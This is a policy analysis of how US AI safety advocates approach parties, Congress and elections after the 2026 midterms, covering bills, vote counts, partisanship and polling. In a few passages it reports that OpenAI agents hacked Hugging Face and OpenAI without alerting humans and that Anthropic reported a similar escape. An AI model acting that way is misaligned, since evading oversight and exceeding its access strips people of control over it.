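# The political strategy of AI safety advocates: one party, both parties, or outside elections

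## Who the advocates are, what they want, and how American law gets made

AI safety advocates are people and groups who want governments to act against severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. They worry chiefly about systems that escape human control and about people who might use AI to kill on a large scale, for example by designing a pathogen. Advocates in the United States roughly agree about the danger but disagree about how much to demand and which politicians to court. The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 intensified that disagreement. Voters gave both chambers of Congress to the Democrats, the party readier to regulate AI, but Donald Trump, a Republican who has dismissed AI's supposed risks to humanity as a "hoax", remains president until January 2029.

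### The fear and the demands

Fear of losing control of AI sets this group apart. Engineers train a modern AI system on enormous quantities of data and then test how it behaves, rather than writing its aims themselves, so they are unsure exactly what they have made. If such a system outperformed people at planning, hacking and persuasion while pursuing something its makers never intended, people might be unable to correct it. Some researchers think the methods behind ChatGPT have made this problem harder, according to a New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) piece on Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

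The fear gained a concrete example in 2026, when swarms of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, together hacked the open-source software platform Hugging Face and OpenAI itself without alerting any human, according to TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). How much worse things could get is a matter of judgement, because there are no past superintelligences to check predictions against. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Yann LeCun, who won computing's Turing Award, has for years called such warnings overblown.

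Advocates' demands range from disclosure to prohibition. The mildest would require frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, to publish a plan for managing severe risks and to report their accidents. California and New York already have such laws. California's SB 53 gives firms 15 days to report a safety incident and sets penalties of up to $1m. New York's RAISE Act requires faster disclosure and sets larger fines. According to an article the Hindustan Times ran in September 2026, California's law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in because it happened during an "evaluation phase" that OpenAI had designed to draw out bad behaviour.

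Requiring outside testing goes further, because a company no longer evaluates its own work. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, wrote in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that Illinois has the nation's first law requiring annual independent safety audits of frontier labs. She and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the federal FRONTIER Act in the summer of 2026. She is now rewriting it so that independent evaluators would work inside the largest labs and developers would have to report near misses as well as accidents. The government could also order a fix, or pause a model, when a developer failed to deal with a catastrophic risk. Bills like these need a legal definition of "catastrophic", which one House bill defines as more than 50 deaths or at least $1bn in damage.

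Under licensing, a company would need permission before releasing a model, much as a drug maker needs approval before selling a drug. Two Senate proposals from 2026 move toward licensing but don't require a licence. One, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would force developers to submit models to the government for testing. The other, which Republican leader John Thune was negotiating with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would reportedly let the government ask a court to block a release.

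Other advocates want to stop some or all advanced AI development. A group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign in December 2026 to halt all frontier AI development, borrowing from the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good law, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, want a permanent ban on superintelligence, or AI more intelligent than humans in every domain. A narrower proposal would ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Connor Leahy, director of the campaign group ControlAI, says congressional interest in that ban has risen sharply, according to Fakti's *Democrats prepare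 an artificial intelligence plan*.

The bills don't divide neatly into mild Republican ones and harsh Democratic ones. The Hindustan Times article called the Hawley–Blumenthal bill the toughest in Congress, and Hawley, its first-named sponsor, is a Republican.

### The organisations

Most of the groups are small and do one job. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund lobbies Congress. It describes itself as nonpartisan and pairs safety with keeping American leadership in AI, a pitch that Republicans can accept. Encode, the Secure AI Project and the AI Policy Network also do advocacy, and PauseAI US campaigns for a halt. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists all four. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute presses for compulsory audits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, wants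 frontier development shut down. The Future of Life Institute makes grants and lobbies. Its head, the physicist Max Tegmark, organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. Stop AI uses civil disobedience.

Two organisations matter mainly for their money. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has been one of the field's largest funders. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Public First Action runs the main election network on the safety side. Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead it, and its biggest known donor is Anthropic, a frontier lab. Anthropic's involvement divides the movement, because some advocates see the company as the best hope of serious rules while others think it is hypocritical for building the technology it warns about.

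The movement began in research and came to politics late. *The Center for AI Policy has shut down*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the closure of a Washington advocacy group, estimated that the movement had three times as many governance staff in research as in advocacy. It attributed the gap to the risk that advocacy will backfire, for instance by making AI policy partisan, while failed research usually only wastes effort. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, still counted only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington in 2026. In *The Flood*, he complained that a narrow strand of tactical thinking dominates them just as employees of the AI labs are about to have fortunes to give away.

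### Who they are not

Other groups use the word "safety" to mean something else. Kate Gage of the Higher Ground Institute sorts AI politics into six camps in *The AI factions* (2026), and three of her distinctions matter most here.

AI ethics groups concentrate on harm that AI already does, such as biased hiring, mass surveillance, and the exploitation of workers. Timnit Gebru, former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, is a prominent figure in this camp. Some in the camp think talk of extinction distracts from the people AI is hurting now, so they compete with safety advocates for lawmakers' attention.

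AI populists oppose the industry's economic and political power, whether or not they fear catastrophe. According to an earlier edition of Gage's *The AI Factions*, other camps answer the question "what is AI?", while this one asks "who has power?" Populists on the left campaign against data centers and corporate money. Those on the right include Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, who worries about jobs, children and religion. In September 2026 Bannon and Sanders appeared at the same Washington conference to demand restrictions, but they disagreed about China. Sanders wanted a treaty with it, and Bannon wanted to cut it off from American AI. Sanders is hard to classify because he is a populist who also asks for the strongest measure on the safety advocates' list.

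Supporters of light regulation think rules would slow innovation, protect big incumbents and hand the lead to China. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, fund Leading the Future, a campaign network that opposes candidates who favour regulation. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, also supports light regulation. The camp wants one federal standard in place of many state ones, rather than no law at all.

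### The rules that make strategy matter

A bill needs a majority in the House of Representatives, which is 218 votes if all 435 members vote. In the Senate most bills face the filibuster, a delaying tactic that 60 of the 100 senators must vote to end. If the president vetoes the bill, two-thirds of those voting in each chamber can override the veto. A president who dislikes a bill but doesn't want to fight over it can leave it unsigned, and it becomes law after ten days, not counting Sundays, if Congress is still in session.

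Every way round the filibuster has limits. Budget bills can pass the Senate by simple majority through a process called reconciliation, but only for provisions that mainly concern taxing and spending. Sponsors also attach unrelated measures to bills that Congress can hardly refuse to pass, such as the yearly defence bill. A bare majority of senators could also abolish the filibuster, as earlier majorities did for judicial nominations.

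Presidents can act without Congress by issuing executive orders. An order directs federal agencies within the powers existing law gives them, and the next president can cancel it. Joe Biden issued one on AI in 2023, and Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office.

Preemption is the rule that industry cares about most. A valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, so a single act of Congress could undo the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into their reconciliation bill. The House passed it, and the Senate removed it, 99 to 1. The White House then tried and failed to get preemption into the defence bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to sue the states, because an executive order cannot override a state law by itself. For safety advocates, a weak federal law that preempts state laws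 could be worse than no federal law, because it could leave the labs with fewer duties. AP reported in December 2026 that lawmakers still had not agreed whether new federal rules should preempt the states.

Most legislative seats are safe for one party, so the primary, in which that party's voters choose their candidate, decides who wins them. Few people vote in primaries, and a crowded field lowers the share needed to win. In New York's 12th district in 2026, Micah Lasher won the Democratic nomination with 39% of the vote to 35% for Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act. A lawmaker in a safe seat therefore has more to fear from the party's own activists than from the other party. This makes voting against Trump on AI riskier for a Republican than it looks from general opinion polls.

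The organisations that fund these contests follow different rules. A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can do research and limited lobbying, but it must stay out of candidate elections. A 501(c)(4) group can lobby freely and do some election work, so long as elections are not its primary activity, and it usually does not have to name its donors. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited money on elections, but it must disclose its donors and may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. A 501(c)(4) can fund a super PAC, whose public filings then list the group but not the group's donors. Both sides use 501(c)(4) groups. Public First Action has its own super PACs, and Build American AI, which has ties to Leading the Future, held roughly $50m from donors it had not disclosed.

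### Counting votes in the new Congress

The Congress that meets on 3 January 2027 will have 56 Democratic senators, counting independents who caucus with them, and 44 Republicans. In the House, a recount in Minnesota on 3 December brought the Democrats to 260 seats, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Republicans have 173. Louisiana will settle the last two seats in runoffs on 12 December. Republicans are favoured to win both, and if they do, the House will be 260 to 175.

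Suppose Democrats bring a bill requiring independent audits of frontier labs, and every member votes. Ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes, so the 56 Democrats would need 4 Republicans. The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) gives the same figure. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 House members, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 30 in the House. Since no party votes as a block on a new issue, the last column below assumes that about a tenth of Democrats (6 senators and 26 House members) vote no.

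| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if all Democrats vote yes | Republicans needed if a tenth of Democrats vote no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 (9% of them) | 10 (23%) |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 30 (17%) | 56 (32%) |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 (25%) | 17 (39%) |

The House is the easy part, since Democrats could lose 42 of their own votes and still pass the bill. A House override would need 30 Republicans, or 28 if Democrats won both Louisiana runoffs. The Senate override is the main obstacle. It depends as much on Democratic unity as on Republican support, because each Democrat who defects must be replaced by another Republican.

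Winning over four Republican senators looks achievable. Thune, Cruz and Hawley have each worked with Democrats on AI safety bills, though not the same ones, and WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reported that Cruz said he hopes the parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". Winning the eleven needed to override a president's veto would be harder. The 99–1 vote is poor evidence that it could be done, because senators were voting to leave the states alone, which required nothing new of any company. The 73–25 vote on 9 November 2026 is better evidence. It advanced a bill that changes federal permitting and includes protection for electricity customers from data center costs. That was a two-thirds majority on an issue related to AI, but the vote was not about the AI labs themselves, and senators were not overriding a veto.

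Trump's intentions are unclear. Before the election he said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, but on 20 November he said he might work with Democrats on healthcare.

### Four routes

An advocate or donor facing these numbers can take one of four broad routes. A bipartisan strategy seeks support in both parties and avoids identification with either. It seeks the votes of the four Republican senators directly, which usually means asking for less. A single-party strategy works through one party's majority, candidates and activists. The clearest example is Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that spent $6.5m in the midterms on candidates who wanted more regulation. Until 2029 this route cannot produce a federal law without Republican help, but it can produce hearings, subpoenas and state laws. Democrats will hold 30 governorships (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026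 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

Bargaining with the executive branch bypasses Congress. So far it has mainly produced the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. Pressure outside elections includes protests, lawsuits, ballot measures and campaigns such as Irreplaceable's.

Advocates can combine these routes, and the tax code makes this easy, since one donor can pay for a charity's research, a 501(c)(4)'s lobbying and a super PAC's advertisements. Public First Action supports Democrats through one super PAC and Republicans through another. Trahan writes bills with a Republican while telling Democrats that the issue won them votes. But some routes interfere with others. A senator whom a safety super PAC tried to unseat in October is unlikely to provide the fourth vote in January, and a protest movement that calls the president a danger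 to humanity will not make his staff more willing to negotiate.

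## How AI safety became tied to party politics, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 neither American party had a settled view on whether advanced AI might escape human control, but advocates' first steps leaned Democratic. Carrick Flynn, the first candidate effective altruists backed on a large scale, lost a Democratic House primary in Oregon that year. After ChatGPT came out in November and officials began asking about AI, advocates took their worries to the people who could act fastest, who worked for President Joe Biden, a Democrat.

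### Advocates and the Biden administration

Few people in government knew how to evaluate a frontier model, and Open Philanthropy funded some who did. It paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, according to Lazzaro (2023), a Fortune summary of a Politico investigation. The Horizon Institute, which places fellows in government, started with $2.9m from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

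The RAND Corporation, a research institute best known for its defence work, went further and helped to write policy. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked in the Biden White House, and Open Philanthropy was a significant funder. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) relayed Politico's finding that RAND had shaped the president's order on AI. According to a later letter to RAND, on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" drafts, mainly for the section on safety and security, and the finished order included all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress. RAND's spokesman described the institute's contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. The six matches suggest that RAND influenced the order, but White House officials may already have wanted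 those measures.

### The order of October 2023 and its repeal

Biden signed the AI executive order on 30 October 2023. According to a Brookings count cited by Pirate Wires, a technology publication critical of his approach, it was the longest executive order any president had issued. The part that mattered most to safety advocates was a short requirement that companies training models above a set amount of computing power notify the government and share their red-teaming results. In red-teaming, testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The order did not stop companies from releasing a model after reporting alarming results.

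Other sections dealt with discrimination, workers, privacy and consumer protection, so Republicans who had no objection to the reporting rule encountered it as part of a long statement of Democratic priorities.

In July 2024 the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, calling it dangerous and left-wing. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. Three days later he signed a replacement that made American dominance in AI the aim of policy. In February Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

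Some of the government's testing of AI models continued after the order ended. Biden's officials had set up an AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department to examine frontier models. Trump's officials renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it continued to examine them. Josh Hawley told reporters in September 2026 that the administration was informally doing some of the testing his own bill would require, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

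### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks thought the safety movement's money explained its politics. In autumn 2025, while he was Trump's AI adviser, he repeatedly denounced effective altruists and accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that would suit it. This is called regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and its largest firms use them to keep out rivals.

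Sacks and his allies made claims about who funds safety advocacy and who would profit from it, and they were largely right about the funding. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Open Philanthropy, held a stake in Anthropic that had reportedly grown to about $500m. He moved it to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law. His defence covers his own conduct but doesn't answer the broader complaint that one donor's money supported the fellows, RAND and much of the advocacy.

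The claim about profit is weaker because it depends on compliance being a fixed cost. If audits cost every developer $5m a year, a lab with revenue of $50bn would spend 0.01% of it on audits, while a start-up with revenue of $20m would spend 25% and might give up. Lawmakers can prevent this by making duties depend on size. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act tied a developer's audits to its revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

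The labs' own behaviour also doesn't fit well with the charge that they want regulation as a shield against competitors. By September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times article, Anthropic's support for California's law was the only case of a lab fully backing a big state or federal proposal. OpenAI's president was paying to defeat candidates who favoured regulation. The danger of capture is greater when companies help to run the system, as they might under Google's suggestion of an industry standards body modelled on the one that polices stockbrokers.

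Sacks aimed at safety advocates, who mostly like technology, rather than at populists who wanted to stop data centers. Leicht argued in autumn 2025 that the advocates were a safe target. No Republican senator belonged to the safety movement, so Sacks could attack it without losing support in his party. If he had been as scornful of people worried about jobs or children's mental health, powerful Republicans would have turned on him. Leicht also blamed the movement's own mistakes and hasty political alignments, and thought a genuine Silicon Valley feud played a part.

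### The dispute over blame

Advocates disagree about how much they contributed to making AI safety partisan. Some who lobbied Congress blame the 2023 executive order. An executive order has no co-sponsors, so people associate it with the president who signs it. On this account, the movement took technocratic ideas to whoever held power, the administration adopted a few, and that was enough to make previously neutral Republicans suspicious of the issue. These critics think advocates should have endorsed only bills with sponsors from both parties, and should have accepted a refusal from Congress instead of going around it. They also think the order did more harm than good, because it reduced the risk of catastrophe only slightly and made later laws harder to pass.

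Republicans seem to have disliked Biden's sponsorship of AI safety policy more than the idea itself. Their 2024 platform promised to repeal his executive order on AI. Some advocates recalled that Republican staff in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to learn the Trump administration's position.

Defenders of the order reply that Congress looked unlikely to act for years and time seemed short. They credit the order with drawing attention to safety testing inside the labs and making it normal to discuss regulating how companies train models as well as how they release them.

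Other advocates think Biden's order hardly mattered in the long run. They argue that once voters care about an issue, two parties that choose their candidates in primaries will take opposite sides on it whatever a small movement does. The parties did keep cooperating on AI after the order. In the 2023–24 Congress a Senate committee approved an AI accountability bill from John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, and in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws. By September 2026 Thune, Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were discussing much stronger measures than Biden's. These would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send in government auditors, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The talks suggest that the order had not turned Republicans against safety regulation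 for good.

The order probably explains why Republicans attacked the issue as Biden's in 2024 and 2025. It explains much less about why party leaders divided in the autumn of 2026, within a week of a surge in public attention. The fatalists' argument also has a problem, because the low public attention that let Republicans and Democrats write bills together gave their leaders little reason to bring those bills to a vote.

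### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Democrats were slow to claim the issue. *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists* (Wilkins, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that party strategists advised candidates during the 2026 campaign not to antagonise pro-AI groups with more than $300m to spend. Alex Jacquez, a former White House adviser who now leads policy at the progressive group Groundwork Collaborative, described a "chilling effect". A candidate who spoke up risked $20m of hostile spending and could expect little in return. Only a few progressives made AI regulation a main part of their platforms.

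Then, on 8 September, 27-year-old researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then briefly at Anthropic. In a thread on the social network X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. He wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

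Others had quit AI labs over safety without causing anything like this. But Coxon's warning followed the Hugging Face break-in and a similar escape that Anthropic had reported, and his former colleagues backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%, though he thought the risk from current models was relatively low. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow how fast they make models more capable. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed. AI shares fell around the world when markets opened the following Monday.

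The first politicians to respond came from both parties. Cruz said on the television programme *The View* that he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning", according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). He recalled Musk telling him that the odds of AI destroying humanity were 10% to 20%. Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce his superintelligence ban. Ted Lieu, a House Democrat, responded by promoting the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep a way of shutting their systems down. He had introduced it in July with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran.

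### The party leaders respond

The congressional leaders replied five days after the resignation and split along party lines. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, spoke first, warning on 13 September that an emergency session to regulate AI would make the US lose the race to China. Two days later he said the labs could police themselves and should slow down if they wanted to, but Congress could not impose a moratorium. He also proposed bringing AI executives to the White House.

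Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, asked on 14 September for a classified briefing on the testing of frontier models, Chinese access to advanced chips and AI-enabled cyberattacks. He said Congress must act if Trump would not, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called the same day for decisive action "immediately" and in line with industry figures' comments about slowing down. Neither committed to a particular bill, although Jeffries cited Lori Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing.

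Trump published six posts about AI that Monday. He called the idea that AI would take over the world a hoax and compared it to the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election and his impeachments, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He told his supporters that those warning about AI and data centers were the same people who had warned about climate change, according to the Hindustan Times' *'Will be bigger than internet'*.

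For advocates, the comparison with climate change was probably the most damaging part. A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders that shows its voters which side of an issue is theirs, and Trump's was unusually direct. He asked Republicans to judge the warnings by who was giving them, and he pointed to familiar opponents. Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax* reported that he also blamed Democrats for promoting the fear, although the week's loudest warnings had come from the heads of companies his administration was trying to help.

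Neither party was fully united. Vance said the next day that companies "building Frankenstein" should stop voluntarily. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected the word "hoax", and the Florida Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session on AI. Among Democrats, Barack Obama, Kamala Harris and Nancy Pelosi endorsed Project Blueprint, an effort to repair the party's relations with the technology industry, on 14 September. Its funder, the venture capitalist Ron Conway, had also supported Leading the Future.

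### The Republican case

Republicans who opposed quick action had reasons that apply even if AI is dangerous, mainly competition with China. They see AI as a source of military and economic power, and they expect an American law to slow American companies but not Chinese ones. An industry witness told a Republican-chaired House subcommittee in September 2025 that a country that faltered could lose whole industries and its influence over global standards, according to EIN Presswire's *Hearing Wrap Up*. In their view, a slowdown would leave the danger in place and give Beijing control of it. China's leaders strengthened the argument in September 2026 by dismissing Silicon Valley's warnings.

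Competition with China is a strong argument against a unilateral American pause, but a weaker one against audits or incident reports, which would take some of the labs' staff and time without stopping their work. Johnson was objecting to a moratorium and an emergency session. Thune, who also wanted to stay ahead of China, told reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without harming America's position. Republicans and safety advocates therefore disagree less about China than about how much delay a particular rule would cause, and nobody has good figures for that.

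The second reason is distrust of regulators. A critic of the Biden years in Pirate Wires complained that officials always put safety first and took too long to make policy that would secure the American lead. Republicans who share that view expect a new AI agency to behave the same way. Trump argued that the government already had ample criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Tillis wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, with real consequences for firms that broke them. Congress could then write some of those rules into law.

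Self-regulation is hard to reconcile with the charge of regulatory capture. If the big labs are using safety to entrench themselves, asking them to draft the rules would make that easier. Trump's objection also conflicts with the charge. He wrote that the regulation the AI leaders wanted would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", whereas Sacks complained that Anthropic stood to gain.

Johnson also gave the most sympathetic explanation of the word "hoax". According to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*, he told reporters Trump meant that people had heard many predictions of imminent catastrophe and that they would not all be dead in ten years. Many people who aren't Republicans would agree. But this is an argument about how likely catastrophe is, and it doesn't settle what to do about a danger that Hubinger puts at one in ten.

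### The backlash against safety groups

While the leaders argued, a harsher campaign began on X. Its participants called safety advocates "doomers" and "woke", and looked for their links to effective altruism. They also attacked METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. The White House joined in by sharing a Pentagon post that called for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) tried to trace the backlash to its sources. Using keyword searches and AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 posts, identified dozens of accounts promoting attacks on AI safety, and sorted their posts into nine themes, including the claims that AI safety is a left-wing cause and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. Most of the themes were old, but posts on all nine increased sharply just after Coxon resigned. Many of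 the busiest accounts belonged to people or groups with ties to the industry or the White House, including Leading the Future and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Johnston is a critic of the industry, and his evidence doesn't fully support his title. He searched for accounts that were making these attacks, so he could not measure what share of all criticism came from people with something to gain. All kinds of posts about AI multiplied after 8 September, so a simultaneous rise in the attacks doesn't prove coordination. He also found prolific critics with no known industry ties, and a few on the left who consider talk of extinction a form of advertising. He conceded that well-funded groups were promoting the warnings too, and that they deserved scepticism. He does establish that companies and donors opposed to regulation were helping to spread the claim that safety advocacy is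 a bought campaign.

The attacks made it more awkward for a Republican to work openly with safety groups. Democrats also had a reason to hold back, because they expected to win at least one chamber in November and seemed content to wait until January, according to NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). Three Senate Democrats, led by Mark Warner of Virginia, introduced an AI security bill without a Republican partner, as PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported. On 29 September, the day companies signed the White House Accord, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not manage to introduce a joint bill before the election.

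## How far voters and lawmakers divide by party

Party leaders can split over AI safety before their voters do, or without them, so Trump's "hoax" posts of 14 September 2026 and the stalled Senate talks don't show that voters are divided by party. If Republican voters want audits as much as Democratic voters do, a Republican senator who backs audits risks the president's anger but probably not the public's. To judge how partisan the issue is, advocates need to look separately at what voters want, how lawmakers behave and which party voters trust. Most of the detailed polling predates Trump's posts, so it can't capture any effect they had on voters.

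### What voters want

The Pew Research Center recruits its survey panel by randomly sampling home addresses, which makes it one of the more reliable sources. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that in Pew's June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. This equality may be temporary. Republicans had been the more worried party, but their share had fallen nine points since 2023, while the Democrats' share had risen from 31% in 2021.

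A year later, the parties looked further apart. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, using online panels that people choose to join. Its sample and wording differ from Pew's, so the two polls can't reliably show a change over time.

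The institute found much smaller differences on policy. It found that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans supported a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. When people had to choose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose standards. Republicans were more supportive than Democrats of measures that sound related to national security, such as export controls. Only 20% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats wanted to bar states from regulating AI, the policy their representatives in Congress have fought over hardest.

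These gaps are uncertain because the groups are small. The margin of error is 4.2 points for the whole sample but larger for Republicans, who numbered only about 339. If the institute interviewed a similar number of Democrats, a gap on the off switch would have to exceed roughly seven points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The five-point gap could therefore be due to chance, or the real gap could be as large as twelve points. On questions with less lopsided answers, the threshold is nearer ten points, and only the 11-point gap on export controls exceeds it.

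Question wording matters at least as much as sample size. When asked only whether they supported a formal review process before release, 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said yes. But the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reported institute polling from about the same time in which 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans backed such a process. The Herald's overall figure, 68%, matches the June question that asked people to choose between a review like the one for new drugs and a light touch. If the Herald's figures came from that question, naming the light-touch alternative was enough to turn a 2-point gap between the parties into a 12-point one.

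*What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), from another pollster, Verasight, reports a survey of 1,690 adults in the second half of June. Nearly nine in ten wanted independent reviewers to examine the most powerful models, and the parties differed by four points. Verasight recruits its panel partly at random, by post and text message, and partly through online targeting (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026), so the agreement between the parties isn't limited to opt-in panels.

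| Poll | Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Same choice, worded differently | 61% | 52% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory standards rather than no regulation | 82% | 77% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Government testing for national security | 56% | 65% |
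| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Export controls to adversaries | 61% | 72% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Independent review of the most powerful models | 91% | 87% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Government power to block a risky release | 83% | 80% |

In June 2026, voters in both parties wanted AI rules, but they may not accept the drawbacks. People can easily agree that a dangerous machine should have an off switch when the question mentions no drawbacks, and support for federal oversight in the institute's poll ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording.

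There is less evidence from after Trump's posts. David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, reported that large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action even after reading about the risk from China, according to posts reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, shortly after Jacob Coxon's resignation. That suggests Republicans had not immediately followed their president. But it was very early, and the people who see a president's posts first are not typical voters.

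### How lawmakers line up

Republicans and Democrats in Congress are much further apart than their voters, at least on AI in general. In June 2026 Anusha Mathur of NOTUS, a news organisation that covers Washington, built a database of members' views. She used their public statements and bills to label them generally critical of AI, generally positive or mixed. For example, sponsoring a bill to protect state AI laws would probably count as critical, and arguing for faster permits for AI infrastructure as positive. She found enough material on 256 members. She emailed every member to check the label, interviewed ten, received statements from 38 more, and adjusted her labels.

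Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical. Fewer than 15% of each party took the other side's position. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told Mathur that bipartisanship had "ground to a halt" during his three years in Congress, and blamed Trump's hands-off approach. As recently as 2024, a House task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats had jointly endorsed 85 recommendations on AI.

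Mathur called her method subjective. Her first version put a dozen more Democrats in the critical group, but she moved them after their press staff told her that their bosses had more nuanced views. Without those changes, about 68% of Democrats would have counted as critical, nearly the reverse of the Republican split. Only one Republican office asked for a change, and it wanted a more positive label. The final figures therefore partly measure how members want to appear, which is useful to a lobbyist but isn't the same as how they would vote. The figures also leave out over half of Congress, and members who have said little about AI may be easier to persuade than those who have said a lot.

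Newsweek found a different pattern by scoring topics separately. It used votes and public statements to rate every member from 1, an AI sceptic, to 5, an AI booster. Its *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that the parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and far apart only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

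Both can be right. A Republican who wants more power plants for AI and also wants the government to test models for bioweapon risks would count as positive at NOTUS but could have a middling safety score at Newsweek. Newsweek's categories come closer to measuring what safety advocates need to know. But a party split between strong supporters and strong opponents can have the same Newsweek average as a party of moderates. Congress has also voted on so few safety rules that the scores must rest largely on what members say.

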